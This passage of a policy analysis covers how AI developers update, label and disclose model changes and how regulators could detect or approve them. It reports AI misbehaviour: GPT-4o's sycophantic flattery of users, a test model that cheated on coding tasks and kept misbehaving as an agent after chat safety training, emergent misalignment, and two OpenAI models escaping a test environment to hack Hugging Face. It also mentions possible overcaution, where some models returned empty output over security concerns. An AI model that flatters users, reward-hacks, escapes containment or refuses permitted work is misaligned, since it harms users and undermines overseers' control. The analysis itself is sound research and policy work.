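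In the two medical cases, the rules on changes probably cause little of the delay to ordinary security patches. American law rarely requires a review of these patches, and the European guidance allows most of them without one. But the European rule may well delay larger repairs, such as a new operating system or a better diagnostic algorithm.

These delays could also have other causes. A patch costs money to develop and test, and it may earn nothing if customers don't ask for it. Seth Carmody, who managed medical device cybersecurity at the FDA, told manufacturers that their customers' purchasing staff "will be asking for security", according to MedTech Intelligence. The future tense suggests that demand was still weak. Firms may also fear breaking a working product, because a hospital pump that fails after an update is an immediate danger, while an attacker may never exploit the original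 flaw.

Some firms may use regulation as an excuse. A large manufacturer employs specialists who should know that the FDA rarely reviews security patches, so it is less likely than a hospital to have misunderstood the rule. Honest mistakes are still plausible, particularly in smaller companies. In MedTech Europe's survey, 91 per cent of smaller device makers found it difficult to hire qualified regulatory staff.

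If a rule really delays patches, they should arrive sooner after the regulator relaxes it. Firms that were only using the rule as an excuse should remain about as slow as before and give another reason. The voting machine rule changed in November 2019 and the FedRAMP policy in January 2025, so researchers could compare the time from flaw to patch before and after those dates. They would need a comparison group that the change did not affect, such as the same encryption modules in products for private customers.

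Delays may have a different mix of causes for AI. Hospitals and counties must install patches on their own machines, and much of their delay seems to occur then. A developer that hosts its own model needs far less coordination, so its patches should arrive sooner, but a mandatory assessment would account for a larger share of the remaining delay. If developers are as unsure about "substantial modification" as hospitals have been about FDA review, some may also wait for assessments that the law does not require.

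## What AI developers have done with their updates

Leading AI developers can change their models for every user overnight, and they choose what to announce. Outsiders therefore rely mostly on what a developer publishes to judge whether it delayed a fix or mislabelled a change.

### What providers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change that materially affects users without any disclosure linking it to a named version and date. To see how well outsiders can follow changes, they scored nine companies that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. Their 29 questions covered topics such as version names, changelogs and safety evaluations. The average score was 16.4 out of 37, and scores ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI.

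| What an outsider might look for | Providers that offer it |
|---|---|
| Release notes or a changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Notes on how the behaviour of individual versions changed | 3 or 4 of 9 |
| Notes that flag safety-relevant changes | 2 of 9 |
| Numerical results from safety tests | 7 of 9 |
| Substantial retesting on major releases | 6 of 9 |
| The exact version behind the company's chatbot | 0 of 7 |
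| A way to match the model in service to its safety evaluation | 0 of 9 |
| Terms of service that permit outside benchmarking | 3 of 9 |

The second row is uncertain because Abraham and Bucknall give four providers in their text and three in the score beside it.

Most of these companies test their models and publish the results, but outsiders can't match the results to the version customers use. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Customers who use the programming interface can select a dated version from August 2025, but the card does not identify which dated version OpenAI tested. Anthropic came closest to providing this information. Its card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the tests used the final released version, but some of the dangerous-capability scores are the highest that any of several internal versions achieved.

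A model can also change many times under the same name. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten releases in 19 months. It recorded those releases in its public notes, so they were not silent by Abraham and Bucknall's definition, but a customer who looked only at the name would not have known the model had changed.

Abraham and Bucknall also examined seven companies that host other firms' models, and found that the same model can behave differently or stay available longer on another company's service. Microsoft's Azure applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own interface does not. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own interface on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's hosting service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. A developer could therefore withdraw a flawed model from its own service while customers elsewhere continue to use it. One host, Replicate, identifies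 each deployment by a code computed from its contents, so a tester can later confirm that it hasn't changed. Because this method is available, the missing link between models and evaluations is at least partly a choice.

The scores come from one rater. A co-author later checked whether the evidence supported them but did not score the companies again. Meta's low score may also partly reflect limited access, because its hosted service was available only as a preview or through a waiting list during parts of the study.

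A more important limit is that Abraham and Bucknall measured disclosure and did not count how many updates were silent. They state that a low score is not evidence of misconduct or deceptive intent. A company might keep quiet about a new filter to avoid helping attackers, or because its engineers thought nobody would notice the difference. The study also did not compare disclosure before and after California's law took effect, so it cannot show whether the duty to publish has made developers more open.

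Relabelling would be hard to detect. At most four of the nine companies describe behaviour changes version by version. Researchers have built tools that detect some changes from outside, but six of the nine companies have terms that prohibit benchmarking or might discourage it. Cohere, which had the highest percentage score for transparency, explicitly bans benchmarking. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause against competing products, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

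### "Experimental" releases and "frontier" models

Companies have also disputed whether a release needed a safety report. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, a document that describes how a developer built and tested a model. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, compared this with Google's earlier voluntary promises. Google had agreed at the White House in July 2023 to publish reports on major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. It made similar promises under a G7 code that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

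On 3 April, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said that the model had no safety report because the release was "experimental", according to TIME. A spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that Google had tested the model before releasing it and that a report was "forthcoming". On 16 April, 22 days after the experimental release, Google published a six-page card for a version it called a "preview". PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* describes the preview as essentially the same model as the experimental one. PauseAI campaigns against the company's safety practices, so its description needs some caution. If that description is right, Google changed the label and published the card although it had barely changed the model.

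In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter, published by PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its promises. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reports that they wanted Google to define deployment as when the public can use a model. Google had already told Fortune that any suggestion that it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate". In response to the letter, it said that its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through rigorous checks "as part of our development process", some of them by the UK's AI Security Institute. But Google told TIME that it had given the institute Gemini 2.5 only after the public release. The two statements are consistent if Google regards an experimental release as part of development, which is what the lawmakers objected to.

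A developer could similarly argue that an experimental release falls within California's exception for access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model. The argument would be fairly strong for a trial with a few hundred testers and weak for a model that anybody can use.

In 2025, OpenAI gave a different reason for publishing no safety report on GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks (Nolan, same article). This argument fits the wording of the White House promise, which covered only models more powerful than the state of the art. However, a model does not become safer when its developer releases a better one. California's test is less open to this argument because it depends on the computing power used in training. A new model above the threshold needs a report even if the same company already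 sells a more capable one.

Google and OpenAI were describing new models, not changes to old ones, so neither case is strictly relabelling. Both companies also gave their reasons openly, so critics could challenge them. The cases are still relevant to modification thresholds because each company interpreted an undefined term in a way that postponed or removed its duty to report, and "substantially modified" is at least as open to interpretation.

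### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

California's law may have had its first test in February 2026, when OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex and faced a complaint about safeguards it had promised. The complaint was not about how an update was labelled, but it shows how a company and its critics can argue over wording the company wrote itself.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treats the model as the company's first with "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, the safety plan that California law requires OpenAI to publish and follow. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached this level, but could not rule it out. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required at that level. These safeguards were meant to prevent behaviour such as deception or sabotage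 of safety research.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI had explained this reading in the system card it released with GPT-5.3-Codex. It judged that the model lacked such autonomy, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on indirect tests. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

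The same could happen with reassessment, since large developers in California write their own criteria for it. A developer that clarifies its criteria on the day it releases an update can adapt them to that update. The state's requirement to publish and justify material changes to a framework helps only if a clarification counts as a material change.

The system card also shows that a version number can reveal little about the size of an update. OpenAI moved GPT-5.3-Codex into a higher risk category than GPT-5.2-Codex because it was the first model to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its cybersecurity tests. The two models performed about equally on two of those tests, with scores of 90 and 87 per cent on one of them. A regulator that looked only at the name or at those two tests could easily have considered the change minor.

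### How quickly OpenAI reversed the GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes these changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy under control. The combined model generally did well in automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. But OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and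 the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, mainly because the trial users had responded well.

A legal duty to repeat the same tests would probably not have stopped this update, because it had already passed them. Assessing each change separately would have been even less useful, since the problem seems to have come from the combination of changes. An independent assessor might have given more weight to the experts' unease.

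OpenAI corrected the mistake within days:

| Date in April 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 | Completed the release |
| Sunday 27 | Concluded that the model was misbehaving, and changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm |
| Monday 28 | Began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

Users therefore received a partial fix about three days after the release began and the full fix after about five. If OpenAI had needed a 20-day assessment before changing the prompt, as in the earlier worked example, the partial fix would have been useless, because OpenAI would have restored the previous version long before the assessment ended. Restoring that version would probably not have required an assessment, since it had already been checked.

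OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be "fairly subtle". It had no reassessment duty to avoid, so this looks like an honest misjudgement. A fine for false labels would probably not have prevented it. Afterwards OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates, and to let problems such as deception and unreliability block a launch. It may not have fully kept the first promise, since it did not add the January 2026 cut in GPT-5.2's thinking time to its model log until February.

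The other repairs with known start and end dates, the withdrawal of the o4-mini snapshot and the restoration of GPT-5.2's thinking time, were also reversals. Restoring the thinking time was not a safety fix, but it took 25 days, which shows that a simple reversal can take weeks if the developer is slow to notice the error.

Reverting to an earlier version fixes a flaw only if that version lacks it. If the flaw has existed since launch, the developer has to build a new fix, and the release date doesn't show how long that took. This is the case with Anthropic's restriction on web fetching. The GPT-4o reversal is therefore a poor guide to how quickly developers repair older flaws.

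### How long a full evaluation takes

The delay from a reassessment duty depends heavily on how long the tests take. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI describes a sequence of automated tests, hands-on testing by experts, safety tests and a trial with a small number of users. For models that may be at the frontier, OpenAI also tests for severe risks such as bioweapons and has people inside and outside the company try to make the model misbehave, which is known as red teaming. OpenAI does not say how long any of these stages takes.

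The GPT-5.3-Codex card offers some clues about which parts of an assessment a developer could repeat quickly. For one biology test, OpenAI had 19 scientists with PhDs answer 108 questions about mistakes in laboratory protocols, so that it could compare the model with experts. It can reuse their results after a patch, when only the patched model would have to answer the questions. Automated tests can also go wrong, and OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 challenges in one hacking benchmark because it had technical difficulties setting up the rest. Red teaming is probably harder to speed up because people have to look for new problems each time.

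Writing the report takes time as well. Google said it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it, but it published a short model card 22 days after the release and apparently a longer report in late June. Google had no legal deadline, so these gaps probably overstate the time it needed. OpenAI published a much more detailed card for GPT-5.3-Codex together with the model. This suggests that a duty to publish at deployment need not delay a planned release. However, OpenAI could prepare its card in advance, and an emergency patch leaves less time for that.

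### Whether a legal duty has delayed a fix

None of the companies in these cases blamed a legal reassessment duty for a late safety fix, but this is weak evidence that such duties are harmless. The GPT-4o, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and original Gemini releases all came in the first half of 2025, before any of the AI duties in California, New York or the EU applied. California's duty to publish should cause little delay even if critics are right about stricter rules, and the EU's duty to pass an assessment first does not apply yet.

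There are also too few fixes to detect occasional delays reliably. If a duty delayed one fix in twenty, a researcher who knew the full history of seven fixes would have about a 70 per cent chance of finding no delay. The researcher would need 59 fixes to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. OpenAI's 2026 log lists seven changes to existing models, but some had nothing to do with safety, and the log lacks the full history needed for such a test.

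Developers sometimes slow down voluntarily, which will complicate any later comparison. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the incident did not trigger any disclosure rule in California. OpenAI still paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also asked California to extend its AI law to models that are still in training or evaluation. If that extension had already been in force, critics might have blamed it for a pause that OpenAI made voluntarily.

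## Experiments on whether a safety fix changes anything else

Most of OpenAI's quick repairs reversed earlier changes, but some safety patches retrain the model. Experiments on small models show that training on one narrow topic can change behaviour on unrelated ones, although most of these experiments used deliberately harmful training data. Regulators would have a good case for exempting retraining patches from reassessment if retraining could repair one behaviour without changing others.

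### Why a small update can spread

A language model uses the same weights for every answer. Fine-tuning on medical questions adjusts those weights to make the training answers more likely, which can also change the model's answers on other subjects. In an influential early experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code. The model then misbehaved on unrelated questions, for instance by saying that AI should enslave humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course, so the apparent intent behind the code seems to have mattered more than the code itself.

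*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) offers an explanation. It found that harmful training in four unrelated domains drew on one small set of internal patterns that the model had before fine-tuning. Suppressing these patterns during fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4 per cent. Training may therefore strengthen an existing general tendency instead of teaching a rule about one topic. Editing the weights afterwards did not remove the tendency, which is a reason to prefer restoring the old weights over patching a faulty update.

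The side effects are also uneven. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers to some test questions much more often than to others, and that the models' internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted which questions these would be. The cause remains contested, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), and reported rates of misalignment can change substantially when a different AI judge scores the same answers. Even the smallest standard fine-tuning add-on can produce emergent misalignment.

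### How far harmful training spread

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) measured how much harmful training data it takes to change a model's answers on an unrelated subject. He fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers. He also fine-tuned the same models on correct answers only, to separate the effect of the harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning itself. He then asked 30 questions, each in six wordings, about whether the model would take more resources or access than its task needed. The table shows by how many percentage points the share of acceptable answers fell.

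| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 | 18.6 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 | 26.5 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 | 30.6 |

With step-by-step reasoning on, Qwen looked almost unaffected until at least 90 per cent of the training answers were harmful, but the same weights gave far worse answers with reasoning off. A developer that tested a patch only at the default setting could miss a large side effect. A later cut in thinking time, like the one OpenAI made by mistake in January 2026, might expose it without any further change to the weights.

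Kaplan's training on correct advice alone more closely resembles a well-meant patch. Qwen's answers about resources and access hardly changed afterwards. Its refusals of harmful requests fell from 87 to 79 per cent, but that test had only 35 questions and could not reliably detect differences smaller than 11 to 23 points, so the fall may be chance. A real decline is plausible, though, because Qi and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safety training.

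An overall safety score may hide such effects. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the average across seven kinds of behaviour did not change, even though two had clearly worsened.

### When safety training goes too far, or not far enough

Teaching a model to be cautious about one topic could make it refuse harmless requests about others, if the training changes its general tendencies. Kaplan's refusal test could not have detected this, because all its requests were harmful, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100 per cent. A test for excessive caution needs harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill a frozen computer program.

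*RADE* (2026) proposes a measure that would register such refusals. The developer gives both versions the same requests and counts how often the outcome differs, for instance because one version answers and the other refuses. Suppose a patch changes the outcome on 60 of 1,000 requests. If all 60 are dangerous requests that the model now refuses, the patch has worked. If 30 of them are harmless, it has a serious side effect. The measure is 6 per cent in both cases, so *RADE* treats it as a guide to which requests to inspect. The measure also misses changes in the content of an answer when both versions reply.

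Safety training can also fix only the behaviour that the tests cover. Kaplan describes a 2025 experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues studied a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and then misbehaved more widely. After further safety training on chat conversations, the model looked well behaved in chat but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A developer that tested the model only in chat could therefore report in good faith that the problem was completely fixed when it was not.

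### Regressions between released versions

Comparisons of commercial models are closer to real updates, but they rarely isolate the effect of a safety fix. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) ran a small manual test of several Claude models on coding tasks and found that newer ones sometimes did worse. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 failed tasks that involved processing lists of items, though results on database and authentication tasks remained stable. On one prompt with missing data, three newer models returned empty output because of security concerns, whereas the older Haiku 3.5 produced a result. The empty output could reflect excessive caution or good judgement.

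In the same test, a function written by Sonnet 4 passed every check one day and failed a security check the next. The researchers suspected an unannounced change to the infrastructure, but a model's output also varies by chance. Chen, Zaharia and Zou reported large changes in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023, but they also found that the same version gave different answers to 2.8 per cent of repeated questions for one model and 7.0 per cent for the other.

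*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a change that is less likely to be due to chance. The researchers ran the same experiment on a dated snapshot of GPT-4o in May and June 2026. Their main measure, how strongly GPT-4o as an evaluator influenced other AI agents, averaged 1.176 over eight runs in May and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. They consider a silent update the only plausible explanation, but a fault in the test could also produce eight exact zeros, for example if the output format changed and their software could no longer read it.

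### Filters, prompts and access limits

Developers can often fix a flaw without retraining, and some of these fixes are much easier to test.

| Type of fix | Can the developer test it alone? | How to reverse it | Possible side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | No, because any answer may change | Restore the old weights | Misbehaviour on other topics, weaker or excessive refusals |
| Separate input or output classifier | Mostly, on stored requests and answers | Restore the old classifier | Blocked harmless requests, interrupted tasks |
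| System prompt | No, because the model reads it before every answer | Restore the old text | Changes in unrelated answers |
| Access limit | Mostly, by checking which actions it blocks | Lift the limit | Failed tasks, or agents that find another route |

A fix to a separate classifier is the easiest kind to check. The developer can run the old and new versions on the same stored requests and examine every case where their results differ. The model behind the classifier stays the same, so a stricter classifier can block a good answer but cannot make the model write a new harmful one. This advantage is weaker for agents, because a blocked step may change what the agent tries next. It also doesn't apply to a patch that loosens the classifier to reduce false alarms, since that may let dangerous answers through.

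System prompts are easy to replace, but even a short instruction can change answers it was not meant to affect. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked models to choose from short lists of items unrelated to safety, such as letters, numbers or colours. They then changed the instructions or settings while keeping the model the same. Telling DeepSeek Flash to answer directly, use lower case or follow a data format shifted its choices enough for the paper's test to flag a difference in at least 99 per cent of audits. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the test flagged minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt, in at most 31 per cent of audits.

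Prompt changes have also caused problems in deployed models. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) notes that xAI's chatbot Grok had three incidents in 2025 involving modified system prompts. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Developers can quickly restore an old prompt, and they can do the same with old weights if they have kept them ready, as the GPT-4o reversal showed.

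### Measuring how much a model has changed

A regulator could check for relabelling by adapting measures that Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) developed for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*. They asked when a modified general-purpose model should count as a new model under the AI Act, which is a different question from whether a high-risk system has undergone a substantial modification. The framework reflects their own views and does not bind the Commission.

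Their preferred measure is the distance between two versions' capability profiles. The tester estimates each version's ability in four broad cognitive domains and adds up the absolute differences. If the original scores 3.0, 4.0, 2.5 and 3.5 and the updated version scores 3.2, 4.0, 2.5 and 3.1, the distance is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. A second update that moved the same abilities equally far in the same directions would bring the distance from the original to 1.2, so the measure can detect a series of small changes. A regulator would compare the total with a threshold.

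This works better for a large gain in ability than for a safety patch, because a model can become much more willing to help with a crime without becoming more capable. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding a profile of the model's tendencies, but leave that for later work.

Their alternative measures how often two versions agree on individual answers:

1. Give both versions the same multiple-choice questions and record the probability that each assigns to every option.
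2. For each question, multiply the two probabilities for each option and add the results. The average over all questions is the observed agreement.
3. Calculate the agreement expected from two independent models with the same average accuracy.
4. Subtract the expected from the observed agreement, and divide by one minus the expected agreement.

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than independent models would show. If only the chosen answers are available, the tester assigns each a probability of 1. Suppose both versions get 80 per cent of four-option questions right and choose the same option 90 per cent of the time. The expected agreement is about 0.653, so the score is (0.9 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.71.

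With the version that uses probabilities, an unchanged model does not always score 1 against itself. For example, it scores 0 if it gives the correct option a probability of 0.8 on every question and divides the rest evenly among the other options. A regulator should therefore compare the old model with itself before interpreting its score against the new one.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider proxies that are easier to measure, such as the computing power or data used for an update. They propose choosing a proxy, varying it in experiments on several models, and measuring the change in each model's capability profile. If the proxy predicts that change well, the regulator could set a threshold for the proxy. Kaplan's results suggest this will be difficult for fine-tuning. He used the same number of examples and the same amount of training each time, but the effect on Qwen with reasoning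 off still ranged from 5 to 43 points depending on how many answers were harmful.

The framework sets no thresholds, which its authors consider mainly a policy decision.

### Detecting a change from outside

Outsiders can detect some undisclosed changes by repeatedly sending a model the same short prompts. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely next tokens (words or parts of words). They tested this on 290 altered versions of five open models and reported an AUC of 0.915, which means the test would score a changed model higher than an unchanged one about 91.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Checking a model every hour would cost about 14 cents a year.

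They then monitored 189 commercial services and found 37 suspected changes in just over four months, but none in OpenAI's 19 services, which included the GPT-4o snapshot that later gave different results in 2026. No provider confirmed a change, so the error rate of this monitoring is unknown. Only 23 per cent of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, supplied the necessary probabilities.

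Chauvin and colleagues' 2026 method detects changes to a model using only its replies. It first finds prompts for which two or more opening tokens are almost exactly tied, because even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie. It samples these prompts 50 times for reference and a few more times later. If one of the tied tokens no longer appears, the model has probably changed. The AUC was 0.9 overall and 0.87 for a single step of fine-tuning.

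Taking only a few samples per prompt produces many false alarms. With two equally likely tokens, three later samples will all be the same a quarter of the time even if nothing has changed. Ten samples would reduce this to 0.2 per cent. Chauvin and colleagues reduced the problem by combining five prompts and, in live monitoring, counting only shifts that lasted at least four days. They found eight such shifts in 53 services over 23 days. A provider's public changelog confirmed one, in which the provider had replaced a Mistral model with a different, larger one.

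Miao and colleagues' list questions can show whether a service has swapped one model for another. With 250 requests per audit, the test was correct more than 99.5 per cent of the time for each of the four models they examined closely. But it allows a false-alarm rate of about 5 per cent, so a daily audit of an unchanged model would produce about 18 false alarms a year. It also can't distinguish a new model from a new system prompt. A regulator with a copy of the assessed model could instead compare the service with that copy, using the method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025).

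All these tests are better at detecting silent updates than mislabelled ones. A test that reacts to one step of fine-tuning can't distinguish trivial changes from major ones, so it adds little if the developer has already announced a "minor" update. In that case, the regulator would have to test both versions for the behaviours that matter and compare the results with the developer's description. Treating every detected difference as a risk would also have drawbacks. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) argue in *Update Opacity* that telling users about every change would overload them, and that notices should cover changes that affect how far people can rely on the system.

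### What would make a fix low-risk

Stricter filters and access limits are the strongest candidates for quick review, provided the developer has tested them on stored requests and can restore the old version immediately. For a retrained model, the developer should provide more evidence, showing that the patch fixes the flaw and doesn't worsen other important behaviours by more than a stated amount. The tests should include harmless requests, agent tasks and every reasoning setting that customers can use.

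A finding of "no significant difference" is weak evidence of no change if the test is small. One of Kaplan's main comparisons used 35 harmful requests, which could reliably detect only changes of at least 14.7 percentage points. Precision improves with the square root of the number of requests, so detecting a change of 3 points would take about 840 requests.

The laboratory results do not show how often real patches cause harm. Kaplan used two small models and deliberately chose harmful training data, while developers patch much larger models with data meant to improve them. In the earlier worked example, a 20-day reassessment was worthwhile if more than 6.25 per cent of patches did serious harm that nobody noticed for 60 days. Estimating the real percentage would require a random sample of production patches, with the weights from before and after each one, which only developers have. Even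 then, a test of 840 questions would probably miss a patch that makes one answer in 10,000 dangerous, although a service that gives a million answers a day would give about 100 dangerous ones.

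## Approving classes of change in advance

A developer can test a stricter filter quickly, but under a reassessment duty the developer may have to wait while somebody decides whether the tests were good enough. A regulator can shorten that wait by agreeing on the tests before anyone has found a flaw. It approves a type of change, with limits and tests, and the developer can later release any update that stays within the limits and passes the tests. The FDA has approved changes to AI medical devices in this way since 2023. FedRAMP, the programme for federal cloud services, has gone further and replaced permission with notification for most significant changes.

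### The FDA's change control plans

The FDA proposed "predetermined change control plans" in 2019, and Congress authorised them in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. The legal basis is section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell the device, and the FDA reviews the two together. If it authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application for each one.

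The FDA explained what a plan should contain in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024):

1. **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists each change it intends to make and the performance it expects. The FDA wants a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Suitable ones include retraining on new data of the same kind, supporting another company's scanner, and improving results for a particular group of patients. The device must keep its intended use. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, whether software will make the changes automatically, and whether they will differ between hospitals.
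2. **Modification protocol.** For each listed change, the manufacturer commits to methods for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update. It also sets the scores that the updated device must reach.
3. **Impact assessment.** The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will control the risks.

When an update is ready, the manufacturer checks whether the plan lists the change and whether it followed the protocol. If both are true, it records its analysis and releases the update. If the plan doesn't list the change, the ordinary rules apply, and the change may be small enough to need no review. If the plan lists the change but the update fails a required test, the manufacturer will probably need a new authorisation. Departing from the plan generally makes the device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA can respond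 with a seizure or an injunction.

Changing the plan itself usually requires a new application too. A manufacturer that seeks clearance by comparing a new device with an older one must use the older device as it was before any changes made under its plan, unless the FDA has since cleared the changed version. This rule makes it harder for small losses in performance to build up unnoticed.

The FDA issued the current edition of the guidance in August 2025. It keeps the three parts, according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, and does not give manufacturers blanket permission to replace a device's model or let it learn by itself.

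### What researchers know about the plans in use

In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) found a plan for only 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 per cent. They also examined what the public can learn about these plans. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that 90 per cent included a list of modifications, 83 per cent a protocol, 74 per cent a way of notifying users and 72 per cent an impact assessment.

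Adoption seems to be increasing in radiology. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* counted 34 radiology AI devices with plans by April 2026, 22 of them cleared by the FDA in 2025. Most of the planned changes concerned retraining, compatibility with other equipment or better algorithms. The public documents averaged 5 out of 8 for completeness, and none described continuous monitoring or the loss of accuracy that would trigger retraining. The FDA's database and its summary of the device did not match for nine of the 34 devices. The full plans may contain details that the public summaries omit.

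These figures don't show whether plans made updates faster or safer, because a manufacturer can hold an authorised plan and never use it. Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* reported earlier that there was little information on whether plans were delivering the efficiencies manufacturers wanted.

At least one manufacturer has updated a device under its plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, which helps to diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity and specificity, the shares of patients with and without the disease whom it classifies correctly. The manufacturer also had to check that the new version did no worse than the old one in subgroups of patients. These are sensible protections against an update that makes the device worse, but a single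 update with nothing to compare it to can't show that the plan saved time.

Safety is harder to measure than speed. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's adverse event database can't capture a gradual loss of accuracy, because that is not a reportable event. A better study would compare updates made with and without plans, recording how long each took to reach hospitals and testing the old and new versions on the same recent patients. It would also have to allow for the chance that manufacturers with plans are better organised than those without.

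Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible "missed opportunity" and suspect as yet unidentified barriers. Alternatively, many manufacturers may have little use for a plan because they generally lock their models after authorisation. In late 2024 an FDA official said the agency had not yet authorised any AI device that adapts by itself, according to Healthcare Dive.

### Planned changes under the AI Act

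Two provisions of the AI Act could support similar plans. Under Article 3(23), only unplanned changes count as substantial modifications. For systems that continue to learn, Article 43(4) exempts predetermined changes that the provider recorded in the technical documentation.

It's unclear whether Article 43(4) covers ordinary updates, in which a developer retrains a model and releases the new version. The European Commission's reproduction of Recital 128 describes learning systems as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". That fits a hiring tool that adjusts itself after every batch of applications, but most AI products don't work this way. A lawyer could also argue that if Article 3(23) already exempted every planned change, the separate sentence about learning systems would be unnecessary.

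But the definition in Article 3(23) applies to all AI systems, and the words "not foreseen or planned" would have no effect if a planned update could still count as a substantial modification. The sentence in Article 43(4) may only clarify that a provider can set limits for a learning system without predicting every adjustment it will make. Schnurr thinks recalibrating a hospital system under a plan declared in advance would probably be exempt. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) also write in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* that the Act already allows change control plans, though one co-author works for the device maker Philips. The broader reading seems stronger, but no court has confirmed it.

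*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act also doesn't specify how detailed the plan must be. Schnurr notes that the first assessment is the reference point for later changes, so providers have a "strategic choice" in how broadly to define it. A vendor could have its hiring tool assessed only for entry-level shop jobs, or for every job a retailer advertises. The broader assessment takes more work at the start, but with the narrower one, a retailer that later uses the tool to hire managers might be making a substantial modification, which would make it responsible for the new assessment.

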